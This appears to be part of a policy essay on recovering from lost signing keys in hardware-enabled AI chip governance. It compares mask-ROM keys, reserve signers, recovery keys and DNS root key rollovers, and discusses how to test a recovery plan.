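Failing closed costs an owner far less if someone can eventually restart the chips. At the November 2026 rental price, the owner of an H100 loses about $4,200 if it is idle for 60 days while the regulator restores its keys. If the chip had three years of useful life left and never runs again, the owner loses about $78,000, or somewhat less if rents fall as the chip ages. With a recovery plan that works nine times in ten, the expected loss after the keys disappear is about $11,600. Halving the chance that the plan fails would save $3,700 of that, compared with $1,900 for halving the repair time.

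### Keys fixed in silicon

The embedded off-switch is the hardest case. Petrie would put the public key that checks licenses in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory prints as part of the chip. If the manufacturer instead wrote the key after printing, someone might write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. But nobody, including the regulator, can change a key in mask ROM.

If every copy of the private key is gone, the only way to make a valid license is to work out the private key from the public one. For a typical 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the best known methods take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A million chips each performing 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second would need about 11 billion years. A large quantum computer could find the key far faster, but it would help thieves as much as owners, so Petrie recommends that some blocks in each chip use algorithms that resist quantum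 computers.

Two of the alternative blocks that Petrie sketches would give an owner a slightly better chance of restarting a chip. One kind shares a secret key with the regulator, so the lost key still exists inside the chip. A laboratory might be able to read it out, but Petrie advises giving every block a different secret, and a chip may have thousands of blocks. The other kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator, and each license consists of 50 of those bits, chosen at random by the block. An owner who had saved about 100 old licenses would know up to half of the bits and could guess a new license in roughly 2<sup>25</sup> tries. Petrie adds a one-second delay to each try, so guessing a license that lasts a month would take about a year.

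A designer therefore has to provide the remedy before the factory makes the chips. Petrie's design allows for more than one public key, so each chip could also store the public key of a reserve pair whose private key stays in a vault. The extra memory costs almost nothing, but thieves would have a second private key to look for, and if they found it, the manufacturer could not remove the matching public key from chips already sold.

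Firmware licensing is easier to repair, because the manufacturer can issue an update that replaces a lost license key. But chips usually check their firmware against a key fixed in hardware. If the manufacturer also lost its signing key, owners would be no better off than with the embedded design.

### Replacing signers while enough remain

When updates can change the list of authorized signers, lost keys must be replaced while enough signers on the old list remain to approve a new one. If a 3-of-5 group loses a third key before replacing the first two, no chip will accept an update signed by the remaining two signers.

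Replacing the first lost key quickly reduces the risk of losing more keys before it is replaced. If each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year, a group that waits a year to replace its first lost key has a 0.23% chance of losing two of the other four in the meantime. If it waits a month, the chance is 0.0017%.

Under the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, changing the list of signers could require more signatures than other updates. Negotiators may want that because three members of a 3-of-5 group could otherwise remove the other two and present the change as routine maintenance. But if licenses need three signatures and a new list needs four, a group that lost two keys could keep issuing licenses for years without being able to appoint new signers. A third loss would then stop the chips.

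A signer could also pretend to have lost its key. If the others add a new key for it without deleting the old one, that signer has two votes.

A spare chip stored since before the change still has the old list of signers, so it will reject anything that only the new signers have signed. It can update its list if someone has kept the message in which the old signers approved the new ones, so the group should publish every such message with no expiry date. The retired signers should then destroy their old keys, because a thief who collected three of them could take over any chip that still had the old list.

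### How the internet replaces its root key

The internet's root key has changed twice, in 2018 and 2026, and both times its operators introduced the new key while the old one still worked. Computers called validating resolvers check the root's signatures using a stored copy of the public key. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) describes how they can learn a new key automatically. A resolver accepts a new key if it is signed by a key the resolver already trusts and remains published for 30 days, which gives the operators time to notice if someone with a stolen key tries to add another.

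IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates of the latest change:

1. On April 26, 2024, IANA generated the new key.
2. On January 11, 2025, it published the new key in the root, under the old key's signature.
3. From February 10, 2025, resolvers that had seen the new key for 30 days trusted both keys.
4. On October 11, 2026, the new key took over the signing.
5. On January 11, 2027, IANA plans to revoke the old key, which it will remove in March.

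The first change was less smooth. IANA's parent organization, ICANN, had planned it for October 2017, but resolvers were sending contradictory reports about which keys they held. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how the operators postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key. They could wait because the old key still worked. The internet community had also agreed in advance how much disruption would justify going back to the old key. According to ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), the problems came nowhere near that level.

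In July 2026, more than 95% of the DNS resolvers that report their keys had the latest one. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days after the switch to the new key that it had gone as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports that some systems had been affected. For a chip authority, 95% would not be enough, because retiring the old key at that point would strand 50,000 chips in a fleet of a million. The authority would do better to base the retirement date on how many chips had confirmed the new key.

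A successor key that devices already trust can also serve as a backup. IANA notes that it could switch to a standby key early if it had to. But IANA creates each successor only after the previous change and plans to keep it on standby for about two years of a three-year cycle, so resolvers have no backup for much of the first year.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers the loss of the key in such a period. Staff would discover the loss at the next signing ceremony at the latest, when the company that maintains the root would still have at least 33 days of signatures. Staff would then have 48 hours to publish an interim key. Because they could not sign it with the lost key, it would have to be installed by hand by resolver operators, who would get at least 30 days' notice. That leaves about one day to spare, and any resolver whose operator missed the notice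 would stop working.

Governed chips can't have this last resort, because someone who runs a resolver wants the genuine root key, whereas a chip's owner might prefer to install their own. A chip authority should therefore create its next successor key as soon as the previous one takes over, or earlier, so that the chips always have a trusted spare.

### Backups, reserves and legal successors

Only a backup can restore the lost key itself. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) describes how staff would rebuild the internet's DNS root key in a new hardware module if all the existing modules failed. They would need both an encrypted backup and credentials held by volunteers outside the organization, called recovery key share holders, so a thief who took only the backup could not use it. If the volunteers cannot be reached, the procedure is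 to generate a new key, but chips with the old key built into their circuits would not accept it. In an agreement among states, backups also make it easier to sign extensions secretly.

Reserve signers hold extra keys that the chips accept from the start. A software manual distributed by Progress Linux similarly advises domain administrators to create at least two keys, sign with one and keep the others on standby. Adding two reserves to a 3-of-5 group makes it 3-of-7, which can survive the loss of four keys instead of two. It also raises the number of three-signer combinations that could authorize chips from 10 to 35. If one state has a seat and nominates both reserves, it can sign alone. Raising the threshold to four would prevent that and still let the group survive three losses.

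A recovery key that can only extend existing permissions is much less useful to a thief than one that can also grant new ones. The chips would accept its signature only on a message that extended their current license or ruleset. If the ordinary signers disappeared, owners could keep using their chips under the last rules they had, though any security flaws in those rules would remain. This is safer than releasing a permanent license from escrow, because the restrictions stay in place.

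The recovery key would still let someone get around a deliberate refusal. If a regulator stopped renewing a smuggled chip's license, for example, the smuggler could bribe the holder of the recovery key to extend it. The holder therefore needs an up-to-date list of refused chips, and several people should have to approve each extension. Designers could also limit the number of extensions. With 12 bits of write-once memory, a chip could count twelve 30-day extensions and then accept no more. That would limit the damage from a stolen recovery key, but chips whose signers never came back would run for only about one more year.

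A recovery key is harder to keep safe if chips need a reply to a new random number at every restart. Its holders could not leave it in a vault, because they would need it whenever a data center lost power.

A law or treaty can name in advance who inherits a signing body's keys if that body dissolves. The DNS root key has been through a change of this kind. According to the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010), ICANN at first managed the key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce. The department gave up its role in 2016, and an ICANN affiliate now does the work under contract. The original key kept signing until 2018. The handover was easier because it had been planned for years and experienced staff stayed on. If a parliament abolished a chip regulator overnight, the successor might inherit the stored keys but have no staff who knew the passwords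 needed to reach them.

Naming a successor also gives a government a way to capture the keys. It could abolish an independent regulator so that a more obedient ministry inherited its powers. Other signers could guard against this by requiring their approval for any successor. They could also limit the successor to extending existing licenses until they had approved it.

The remedies need different people's consent, and most of them become impossible at some point.

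| Remedy | Who would have to agree | Latest time to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies | The signer, and its fellow signers if they want to know how many copies exist | When the signer creates the key, if its equipment will not export the key later |
| Reserve signers | Every state whose vote the reserves would dilute | Before the quorum is lost, or before manufacture if the chips' public keys are fixed |
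| Replacement signers or shares | The number of surviving signers that the rules require | Before the quorum is lost |
| Extension-only recovery key | Every state that would lose the power to stop the chips by refusing to sign | The same as for reserve signers |
| Legal successor | The legislature, or the members of the treaty | Before the signing body dissolves |

States are likely to resist reserve signers and recovery keys most, because both weaken a veto. They may accept these measures more easily before they know which states will want to use a veto.

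### Getting the repair to the device

A new key or license helps only if it reaches the device. Three companies have had to solve this problem after certificates in their products expired. All three still had their private keys and could sign replacements, so their experience is evidence only about delivery.

On March 7, 2018, Rift headsets made by Oculus, a virtual-reality company owned by Facebook, stopped working because a certificate for part of their software had expired. Oculus said the expired certificate also "blocks our standard software update path" (Sophos News, 2018). It released a patch about 20 hours after first acknowledging the fault (GamesIndustry.biz, *Oculus Rifts stop working*, 2018). People who could not open the Oculus app had to install the patch themselves, after which the app could fetch an update with a new certificate (Tom's Hardware, *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift*,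 2018). This worked because the headset depended on an ordinary PC, which would run a repair program its owner had downloaded.

In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which stream media to televisions and speakers, failed in a similar way. Google told PhoneArena that the certificate authority it used to authenticate the devices had expired (*Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?*, 2025). The devices could still receive firmware over the internet, so Google began sending a repair on March 13 and declared the fault fixed on March 17.

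Many owners had meanwhile made things worse by resetting their Chromecasts. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, observes that people naturally try a factory reset when a gadget fails. A reset Chromecast could not be set up again, and also needed a new version of Google's phone app, which Google (2025) expected to reach everyone on March 20. The owner of a governed chip might make the same mistake by restarting it, so the regulator's first message in an outage should probably tell owners to leave their chips switched on.

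In both cases, some users got their devices working by setting a clock back to before the expiry date. A governed chip has to prevent that trick, so its owner would have to wait for the official repair.

The expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates is less disruptive. Most Windows PCs use certificates from 2011 to check the software that starts the machine. Three of these certificates expired between June 24 and October 19, 2026, according to dates Notebookcheck took from Dell. A PC without the 2023 replacements still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer get new protections for the early part of startup, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). For example, it may miss future lists of startup programs that Microsoft has found unsafe, as Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline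 as Certificate Expiration Nears* explains.

Microsoft could therefore replace the certificates gradually, with no emergency on the day they expired. Notebookcheck's *Windows Secure Boot certificates start expiring June 24* reports that some older PCs have no fix but can still be used. These machines will become less secure over time. A governed chip that kept its last ruleset forever would be in much the same position, except that its owner might welcome a flaw that nobody could repair.

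A chip that fails closed needs a way to accept repairs after the rest of it has stopped. The small processor that checks licenses and firmware should keep running and accept repairs without a current license. It should also accept them from a storage drive, since a data center may have no outside connection. Each repair must still be signed with a key the chip trusts, or the repair route would become the easiest way to unlock the chip.

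### Testing a recovery plan

Audits and written procedures are useful evidence, but they don't show that a recovery will work. ICANN (2024) announced that outside auditors had found no exceptions in the management of the root key for the fourteenth year in a row. One of those years was 2020, when a broken safe delayed a ceremony by four days. IANA also reviews its disaster procedure every year, but since 2022 the procedure's log has recorded only new version numbers and dates. Staff added the plan for a long absence in April 2020, the month they needed it.

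Changing the key regularly is a better test because real devices have to accept the new key. IANA gives keeping procedures and software ready for a new key as one reason for its three-year cycle. The DNS root's first key had been in use for eight years when it was replaced, and the change was delayed by contradictory reports from a system that had never changed keys before.

A chip authority could also rehearse a total loss without risking its main keys. It could give a few hundred chips their own license key, destroy every working copy of that key, and ask staff to restart the chips using only the recovery plan. The test should include chips that have lost power, chips that have spent a year in storage, and a site with no outside connection. To test its backups, the authority could restore a key onto another manufacturer's equipment and use it to sign a message, which anyone with the public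 key could verify.

Signers who rarely use their keys should prove every few months that they still have them. Each could sign a new random number that someone else chooses, so that an old signature could not be reused as proof. The signed message would need a format that no chip would accept as a license.

The authority should publish how long each rehearsal took, how many chips failed to restart and why. If 300 chips restarted without a failure, outsiders could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar chips would fail under the same conditions. They could conclude much less about the plan as a whole, because a missing password or an absent official would affect all 300 chips at once. Even ten successful yearly rehearsals would be compatible with a plan that failed a quarter of the time. Monthly rehearsals would provide as much evidence in less than a year, but they would test well-practiced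 staff, and a real loss might come after half of them had left.
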